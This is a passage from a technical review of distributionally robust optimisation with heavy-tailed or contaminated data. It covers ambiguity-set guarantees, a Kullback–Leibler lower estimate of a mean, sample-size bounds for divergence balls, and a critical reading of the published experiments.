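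There is one constraint for each decision, usually infinitely many. Fang and colleagues combine them into a single *hinge constraint* by drawing z at random from a distribution that covers all feasible decisions:

E_z[ max( E_Q[f_z(ξ)] − (1/n) Σ f_z(ξᵢ) − r, 0 ) ] ≤ 0.

The quantity inside the outer expectation is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero for almost every z. Continuity then extends the constraint to every z. The computation uses only a finite sample of decisions, which removes constraints and so makes the set larger and the answer more cautious.

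Setting z equal to the chosen decision x shows that the worst-case risk of x is at most its average loss plus r. This bound is finite for any tail, but it protects the decision-maker only if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. The tail assumption therefore affects the guarantee through the choice of radius.

To choose r, Fang and colleagues start with a bound for one fixed decision. With probability 1 − δ, its true expected loss exceeds the sample average by at most h(log(1/δ))/√n, where h depends on the tail. They then cover the feasible decisions with a fine grid and apply the bound at each grid point. If decisions have m coordinates and norm at most R, and K limits how fast the expected loss changes with the decision, the radius is

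r = (1/√n) [ h( m log(1 + 2RK√n) + log(1/δ) ) + 2 ].

Up to logarithmic factors, r shrinks like 1/√n regardless of the outcome's dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true expected loss of the chosen decision is then at most the worst-case value.

For heavy-ish tails they assume that losses are *sub-Weibull*. A loss with its mean subtracted, X, is sub-Weibull of order θ if, for some c,

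E[ exp( (|X|/c)^θ ) ] ≤ 2.

Order 2 covers tails like those of the normal distribution, order 1 covers exponential tails, and orders below 1 allow heavier tails. The analyst has to supply an upper limit on the smallest valid c. When the order θ is below 1, the simple 1/√n bound also requires δ to be at least 2 exp(−c′n^(θ/(2−θ))), where c′ is a constant that depends on θ. Smaller values of δ add a term that scales as n^(−1/θ).

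The theory does not cover L, because no power tail meets the sub-Weibull condition, and Fang and colleagues leave Pareto-type tails to future work. The condition also excludes lognormal losses, because the exponential of any positive power of a lognormal variable has an infinite mean. Fang and colleagues' guarantees therefore do not cover their tests on lognormal and Pareto demand. The limit Ω has a similar difficulty, because the second moment is itself a mean and the sample alone cannot supply a reliable upper limit on it.

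A *median of means* would relax the condition on losses. This estimator splits the sample into blocks, averages the losses in each block and takes the median of the averages. If the data are clean and the variance is at most σ², its error is of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n). A targeted set built on it could therefore cover L if the analyst knew σ and Ω.

Fang and colleagues instead propose this estimator for contaminated training data, and say that it keeps the 1/√n rate when a constant share ε of the data are outliers. But the bound they cite applies only when δ is at most exp(−(1 − 2ε)²n/8). For such δ, the bound is at least 3.3σ at every sample size, so it does not show that the error shrinks as n grows. A fixed share of outliers can leave an error of order σ√ε however large the sample is.

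### Estimating a heavy-tailed mean from below

A lower limit on the mean of a non-negative quantity can be useful without any tail assumption. If the sample misses a rare huge value, the true mean is higher than it appears, so the lower limit still holds. Van Parys and Zwart study this case. They want an estimate of the mean μ of a non-negative reward that rarely exceeds μ, because a decision-maker who overestimates her reward will be disappointed. The loss is minus the reward, so it cannot exceed zero, and the extreme observations are large gains rather than large losses.

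Their estimate is the lowest mean among distributions Q on the non-negative numbers with KL(Pₙ, Q) ≤ r, where Pₙ is the empirical distribution. As in the confidence set of Chan and colleagues, Pₙ is the first argument of the divergence, so Q can also put probability where no observation fell. In the usual case, the minimising Q multiplies the probability of each observed reward u by a factor proportional to 1/(a + u), where a > 0 depends on the sample and r. Each reward then contributes to the estimate in proportion to u/(a + u), which levels off as u grows. If the earlier sample of 99 values of 1 and one of 1,000 is treated as rewards, the estimate at r = 0.03 is 1.19, compared with a sample mean of 10.99.

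With r = λ/n, they prove that

Pr(estimate > μ) ≤ (eλ log n + e²) e^(−λ)

for every distribution of non-negative rewards with a finite mean, whenever n ≥ 2 and λ > 1. For n = 1,000, taking λ = 8.1 brings the right-hand side just below 5%, and the radius is 0.0081. If rewards follow the distribution of L, the estimate is then typically around 1.42, compared with a true mean of 1.5.

They compare it with five alternatives:

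| Estimate of the mean reward | Protection against overestimating | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean minus a constant | weak | one windfall can make it too high |
| Lowest mean in a Wasserstein ball of fixed radius | weak | same as above |
| Mean of rewards capped at a high level, minus a correction | strong | needs a numerical moment limit |
| Sample mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | strong if the variance is finite | one windfall can make it far too low |
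| Lowest mean in a matching total variation ball | strong | never higher than the Kullback–Leibler estimate |

At order 1, the Wasserstein estimate is the sample mean minus r, or zero if that is negative. Van Parys and Zwart illustrate its weakness with the distribution of L. They set r = 0.096 and use a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.011, which gives the same bias in large samples. For n = 10,000, the chance that the Wasserstein estimate is too high is about one in 90,000, according to the large-sample formula. The corresponding chance for the Kullback–Leibler estimate is below 10^(−44), by the bound above.

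A single very large reward can lower an estimate that uses the standard-deviation penalty. A reward of dn raises the sample mean by d and the penalty by about d√(2λ), so the estimate falls when λ is above 1/2. By contrast, if r tends to zero, the probability that the Kullback–Leibler estimate is too low by a fixed amount falls exponentially with n, at least as fast as it does for the sample mean.

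Their main theorem applies to estimates that are computed from the empirical distribution and meet the same guarantee for every non-negative reward. When rewards have a power tail, any such estimate is no higher than a Kullback–Leibler estimate with a slightly smaller radius, with probability approaching one.

This is consistent with the infinite worst-case risk of Kullback–Leibler balls around heavy-tailed losses. If P is the distribution of L, the distributions Q with KL(P, Q) ≤ 0.011 have means from 1.404 upwards without limit, because Q can put about 1.1% of its probability anywhere. Rewards cannot fall below zero, so moving this share can lower the mean only a little, but moving it far enough to the right can raise the mean to any level. If L is a loss, we need an upper bound on its mean, and the ball gives only a lower bound. Van Parys and Zwart say that outcomes unbounded in both directions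 would need at least a further assumption, such as a finite moment of order above 1.

### How many draws does a divergence ball need?

Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, asks when the worst-case risk over a ball around a sample is close to the worst-case risk over the ball around P. Li assumes that the loss lies between −B and B, so both risks are finite. Even so, for some divergences, no fixed number of draws guarantees a given accuracy for every P.

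Suppose that under P a loss equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 around P, restricted to outcomes possible under P, has a worst-case mean of p + 0.1 for any positive p up to 0.9. If a sample contains only zeros, the same construction around the sample gives a worst-case mean of zero. For any sample size n, this happens with probability at least one half when p is at most 1/(2n).

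For an allowed error a, Li's results for the common divergences are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Ball around P | Draws that suffice for every P |
|---|---|
| Power divergence, s > 1 | (B/a)^max(2, s/(s−1)) |
| CVaR at level β | B²/(βa²) |
| Kullback–Leibler | (B²/a²) exp(4rB/a) |
| Total variation, Hellinger, Burg entropy, reversed chi-squared | no finite number |

A power-divergence ball keeps the risk of an unbounded loss finite only if the tail index exceeds the same exponent, s/(s − 1). A slowly growing divergence lets rare outcomes matter more, so it requires a lighter tail or more draws. The number of draws grows like (B/a)² for chi-squared, as for an ordinary average, and like (B/a)³ for s = 1.5. Li also proves that the exponential dependence for Kullback–Leibler is unavoidable.

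For total variation and Hellinger distance, the problem disappears if the ball can include distributions that put probability on outcomes impossible under P, because the worst case then no longer depends on whether a rare outcome has a tiny probability or none. Li considers a fixed loss and leaves the choice between decisions to later work. The results also require the limit B to hold for unseen losses, so the largest loss in the sample cannot serve as B.

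### Why clean data cannot reveal ε

How much the future distribution will differ from the past one cannot be estimated from past data alone, however large the sample. Suppose the training data come from P₀ and the decision will be used under (1 − ε)P₀ + εH. Neither ε nor H affects the distribution of the training data, so every sample is as likely when ε is 10% as when it is zero. A test on the training data that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when ε is zero will therefore detect 10% contamination only 5% of the time, whatever the sample size.

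The decision-maker has to choose ε according to how much future contamination to protect against. A larger sample is no reason to reduce ε, although a radius that allows for sampling error should shrink as the sample grows. Held-out data from P₀ cannot show how much protection is worthwhile, because they contain no deployment contamination. Fang and colleagues choose their radius by performance on held-out data, which is a sensible way to deal with sampling error only.

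Data from a past crisis or another region allow the decision-maker to compare decisions under that particular shift, and can put a lower limit on its size. For example, suppose losses below 10 have probability 99.9% under P₀, as they do for L, but had probability only 95% during the crisis. Contamination leaves every event at least 1 − ε of its original probability, so the contaminated share ε was at least 1 − 0.95/0.999, or 4.9%. If the probabilities are estimated, this limit needs a margin for sampling error.

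An upper limit on future contamination requires an assumption about how shifts arise. If no shift occurred in the last 50 years, and each year has the same independent chance of one, the 95% upper limit on that chance is 5.8%. This limit supports a budget for the frequency of shifts, but only if future shifts occur at the same rate as past ones.

The worst-case risk depends on the expected loss under H as well as on ε, so a reliable value for ε is not enough to determine it. The Bahadur–Savage limit also applies to this expected loss, because it is a mean, and a validation set usually contains few observations from shifted conditions. Without a tail assumption, testing a decision on ten past crises gives no upper limit on its expected loss in the next one.

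## Which ambiguity sets did better in tests?

New ambiguity sets usually did better in tests than the alternatives. However, the researchers who proposed the sets ran most of the tests and chose the alternatives and the contamination. The tests addressed different problems, and some involved neither heavy tails nor contamination.

| Test | Heavy tails | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering, Chen and colleagues | tail index of 3 | none, or 10% or 20% at deployment |
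| Stock ordering, Fang and colleagues | only with Pareto demand | none |
| Stock ordering, Das and colleagues | from the contamination | a small share of demand |
| Insurance and equity losses, Deo | the main concern | none |
| Regression, Fang and colleagues | none | 20% of the training data |
| House prices, Chen and colleagues | none | none, but the test houses are in another region |
| Online comments, Chen and colleagues | none | none, but the worst group counts most |

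### Heavy-tailed demand

Chen and colleagues tested the shopkeeper's problem with five products and the same costs of 3 per unsold unit and 8 per unit short. Demand for each product followed a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, centred on 30, so its tail index was 3, like that of L. In each of 100 repetitions, they drew 2,000 training observations and 500 test observations.

The bulk set method minimises

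(1 − ε) × (average loss inside the bulk set) + ε × (largest loss inside it).

Chen and colleagues compared it with three methods based on Kullback–Leibler balls and the outlier-robust Wasserstein set. For each method, they tried more than 20 values of one main setting, such as ε or the radius, and scored each value by half the sum of the mean and standard deviation of the test cost.

On uncontaminated data, the bulk set had no clear advantage. At its best ε, it did about as well as the best of the other methods. At large ε it was too conservative, and both the outlier-robust Wasserstein set and one of the Kullback–Leibler methods scored better.

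A second experiment, which varied the number of simulated draws, is more informative about heavy tails. One rival method uses a Kullback–Leibler ball around a Bayesian predictive distribution, which is approximated with draws. Increasing the number of draws from 25 to 4,900 made its decisions worse at large radii, because their low variance came with a very high average loss, as one would expect when the true worst-case risk is infinite. The bulk set's results were already stable with 50 draws, because the draws are used only to estimate an average over a bounded region.

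This is good evidence against Kullback–Leibler balls around heavy-tailed models, but it does not show that bulk sets beat divergence balls in general. The stock-ordering test did not include a chi-squared ball, which also keeps the worst-case risk finite at a tail index of 3.

Fang and colleagues tested their targeted set, which limits how much the expected loss of any feasible decision can rise. In their test, a shopkeeper orders three products to minimise CVaR over the worst 5% of costs. Demand follows a truncated normal, a rescaled chi-squared, a lognormal or a Pareto distribution. The Pareto tail indices are 2.25 and 2.41, so Pareto demand has a finite variance but a heavier tail than L. They compared the set with the sample average and an order-2 Wasserstein ball. They left out the order-1 ball because, for this kind of cost, it leads to the same orders as the sample average.

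Over 50 trials, the targeted set had the lowest average test cost for all four distributions. Its lead over the Wasserstein ball was small for truncated normal demand and clearest for the heavier tails. With lognormal demand, the three methods were close for one product, but the targeted set's lead grew with three and five products. The Pareto result matters most here because the theory behind the targeted set does not cover power tails.

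Fang and colleagues used samples of 10 to 150 observations and held back a fifth of each to choose the radius. This makes tuning difficult, because they had only two observations to tune on in the smallest samples and 30 in the largest, and the worst 5% of 30 observations is only one or two. The results therefore show how the methods perform when the radius is close to a guess, which is realistic for a new product but may not be for a firm with years of records. Fang and colleagues also mention exploratory runs with other parameter values, which they left out of the figures.

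In earlier tests by Das and colleagues, the moment-based order beat the ordinary one at high service levels, but this is weaker evidence. The tests mixed a small share of a heavy-tailed distribution into exponential or lognormal demand, and the ordinary order made no allowance for this contamination. The result shows that some protection is better than none, but not that a moment set is better than another robust method.

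Deo applied the extrapolated-tail construction to Danish fire insurance losses and to the Fama–French factors, a standard set of stock-market return series. The resulting tail-risk estimates were much less conservative than those from Wasserstein balls and standard divergence balls, and Deo reports that they did not understate the risk. They also changed little across a range of radii and intermediate shares β₀.

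With real losses, nobody knows the true CVaR at very rare levels, so a lower estimate is not necessarily a more accurate one.

Deo's numerical study of *delta hedging* avoids this difficulty by testing a decision. A trader who has sold an option holds some of the underlying shares to offset changes in the option's value, and has to decide how often to adjust the holding. Choosing the frequency with the extrapolated-tail estimate led to smaller extreme hedging errors than choosing it with standard worst-case estimates.

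### Demand surges after the decision

In two further versions of their stock-ordering test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10% or 20% of the test observations with surges in demand for all five products at once. During a surge, demand rises from 30 to around 90 for the first product and 114 for the fifth. The bulk set had the lowest score at both levels of contamination and the best trade-off between the mean and variance of cost.

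The comparison with the outlier-robust Wasserstein set is not quite fair, because that set is meant for corrupted training data and the training data here were clean. Chen and colleagues fixed its transport radius at 5 in the main comparison and varied only its outlier share. In a separate run with 20% surges, they fixed the outlier share at 20% and varied the radius from 0 to 50, which made only a modest difference. The fixed radius is therefore probably not why the set did worse, and a more likely reason is that it was designed for a different problem, corrupted training data.

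The contamination also favours cautious methods because it consists of surges in demand. For the first product alone, the order with the lowest average cost is about 37 without surges and about 47 when surges make up 20% of outcomes. A method that orders too much for normal conditions therefore does better when surges occur. It would do worse if demand collapsed, but Chen and colleagues did not test that.

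Almost all of the contamination from the surges also falls inside the bulk set, where the method assumes it will be. With the stated parameters, the surges lie about 8.5 units from the centre, in the scaled distance that defines the region, while the region typically extends to about 13. The test doesn't show how the method performs when contamination falls outside the region, a case the theory covers only with a separate moment bound.

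Choosing ε is also a problem. Chen and colleagues plotted the test score for every value of ε, so the lowest point on each curve is the result for a user who happened to choose the best value. A large ε was too cautious when there were no surges, and a user cannot tell from clean training data whether surges are coming.

The score is noisy when tails are this heavy. Costs have a tail index of 3, so they have finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, and a few extreme demands can dominate the variance of 500 test costs. Averaging over 100 repetitions reduces this noise but does not eliminate it.

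The results were less sensitive to the tail budget γ, the maximum probability that the bulk set may leave out. At 20% contamination, values from 0.05 to just under 0.10 gave similar results. At 0.043, the smallest value that the 1,000 observations held out for calibration allow, the most extreme observation alone fixes the set's boundary, and the decisions became unstable. At 0.10 and above, the set was too small for its largest loss to provide much protection. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing γ so that about ten calibration observations lie outside the set.

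The bulk set was also the fastest method:

| Method | Average run time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Bulk set | 1.3 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball around the data | 1.7 |
| Kullback–Leibler balls averaged over 50 fitted models | 2.4 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball around the predictive distribution | 3.6 |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein set | 23.5 |

The bulk set took 1.3 seconds, of which 1.0 was spent drawing samples. Its solver used 1,250 draws, compared with 2,500 for the two Bayesian Kullback–Leibler methods, which explains some of the difference in speed. But the bulk set would have needed far fewer draws than that, so its speed advantage looks real.

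### Corrupted training data

Fang and colleagues tested the outlier-robust Wasserstein set in a regression with the kind of corruption it was designed to handle. The clean inputs are normally distributed, and each clean response is an exact linear function of them. An adversary corrupts 20% of the training data by multiplying the inputs by 10 and the response by −100, and adding 0.1 to the response. The corrupted points therefore follow a linear pattern whose coefficients are −10 times the true ones.

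Fang and colleagues compared a version of the targeted set that estimates expected losses by a median of means with the outlier-robust set and a standard Wasserstein ball. They measured each method's excess risk on clean data over 50 trials, with up to 100 training observations and between 1 and 50 inputs.

The standard Wasserstein ball barely improved with more data, because its centre remained contaminated. The outlier-robust set worked reasonably well with few inputs but did less well as their number grew. With 50 inputs, the median-of-means version was clearly the best.

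Fang and colleagues then varied the scale of the corruption from 5 to 20, with 50 observations and 10 inputs. The outlier-robust set did worst at intermediate scales and recovered at the largest ones. They explain that moderate outliers are harmful but not far enough away for the method to trim them reliably. The median-of-means version gave nearly the same results at every scale.

This is direct evidence about training contamination, and the outlier-robust set was a well-chosen rival. Fang and colleagues ran it with two outlier shares, the true 20% and 40%, so that one poor choice would not put it at a disadvantage. However, they tuned all the methods on held-out data after removing the 20% of observations with the largest errors. This requires knowing the true contamination share, which a user would have to guess.

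The test says little about heavy tails, because clean normal data contain few genuine extremes for the methods to discard by mistake.

### Shifts without heavy tails or contamination

Chen and colleagues also predicted Californian house prices with a linear model. They trained it on the eastern half of the data, left out the next 30%, and tested it on the western 20%. They chose each method's settings by cross-validation within the east, holding out whole geographic blocks. With the bulk set, the average error was $107,000, compared with $123,000 for an order-1 Wasserstein ball, the best rival. Over the worst 2% of errors, the averages were $239,000 and $265,000.

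Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the settings on the test data, picking those with the lowest average over the worst 2% of errors. Using the test data this way does not allow a fair comparison of methods, but it shows how much the tuning matters.

| Method | Average error, tuned in the east | Average error, tuned on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk set | $107,000 | $93,000 |
| Order-1 Wasserstein ball | $123,000 | $98,000 |
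| Ridge regression | $132,000 | $100,000 |
| CVaR | $130,000 | $119,000 |
| Ordinary average loss | $127,000 | $127,000 |

The bulk set's lead over the Wasserstein ball falls from 13% to 5%. Ridge regression, an old method that penalises large coefficients, improves by $32,000 and ends up close to both. The eastern cross-validation included the best values for all three methods but did not select them for the Wasserstein ball or ridge regression, so much of the original gap came from tuning.

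The formulas help explain why the methods give similar results. For this loss, both the largest error inside the bulk set and the penalty from the Wasserstein ball include a term that grows with the size of the coefficients. All three methods therefore shrink the coefficients, though by different amounts and in different directions.

The 100 repetitions in this test all used the same houses and the same split between east and west, so they represent only one shift. Only random steps in the methods changed. The bulk set also did well with a narrower gap between the regions, or none, but these are variants of a single geographic shift. The test does not cover heavy tails, because the data cap prices at $500,000, or a small contaminated share, because every test house comes from the west.

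The shape of the bulk set affected the results. Chen and colleagues used one region for the house characteristics and a separate interval for the price. With a single ellipsoid for both, changing ε had almost no effect on the predictions, because the ellipsoid included the eastern relationship between characteristics and prices. A box gave less stable results at small ε.

The bulk set was again the fastest, taking 1.4 seconds including cross-validation. The Wasserstein ball took 6.2 seconds, a chi-squared ball 14.4 and a Kullback–Leibler ball 41.9.

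The last test uses CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The aim is good accuracy in the worst-performing of 16 overlapping groups. Each group contains the comments that mention a particular identity, such as Muslim or female, and have one of the two labels. Chen and colleagues added a bulk set to GroupDRO, which minimises the highest average loss across known groups. They trained a linear classifier on word counts and chose ε by the worst group's accuracy on validation data.

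| Method | Mean accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO with a bulk set | 0.828 | 0.516 |
| GroupDRO | 0.770 | 0.456 |
| GroupDRO on the filtered data | 0.768 | 0.453 |
| Bulk set without groups | 0.899 | 0.185 |
| Chi-squared ball | 0.798 | 0.247 |
| CVaR | 0.835 | 0.230 |
| Ordinary average loss | 0.891 | 0.022 |

The bulk set method's improvement must come from the added weight on the largest loss. The method also drops unusual comments, since it trains only on those inside the bulk set, but GroupDRO did no better on the same filtered data (third row). The fourth row shows that the added weight is not enough without the group information, which CVaR and the chi-squared ball also lacked.

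An accuracy of 0.516 is still poor, since tossing a coin would give about 0.5 in every group. Chen and colleagues used a simple classifier to compare the training objectives under equal conditions. When they replaced it with a small neural network, the bulk set again helped the worst group (0.485 against 0.425), but its mean accuracy was lower than GroupDRO's (0.829 against 0.856).

The selected ε was 0.45. It is implausible that 45% of future comments could come from an arbitrary distribution, so ε here is a tuning parameter rather than a contamination share. The test is useful evidence about unequal performance across groups, but it provides almost no evidence about heavy tails or contamination.

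### Good decisions and reliable promises

The tests by Chen and colleagues and Fang and colleagues measure how well the chosen decisions perform, but they do not check the robust guarantee, which is that the actual loss stays below the worst-case risk the method calculates.

A method can choose a good order and still badly underestimate its cost. Suppose demand follows L, the bulk set holds 99.3% of the probability, and ε is 1%. The bulk set method orders about 1.55 units, and its objective gives a cost of about 2.4. If 1% of future demands are then 1,000, the order is still almost the best possible, but the average cost is about 82. The method would do well in a test that compared only orders, but a shopkeeper who had set aside enough money for a cost of 2.4 would have far too little. Adding a separate allowance for losses outside the bulk set would cover the difference, but only if she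 had known a valid moment bound in advance.

None of these tests compares a bulk set with an extrapolated tail or a targeted set. They also don't combine power-tailed clean data with corrupted training data, where genuine extremes are hardest to tell from errors. A more demanding test would include both the comparison and this combination of data, place contamination inside and outside the bulk set, and fix every setting before anyone saw the test data.
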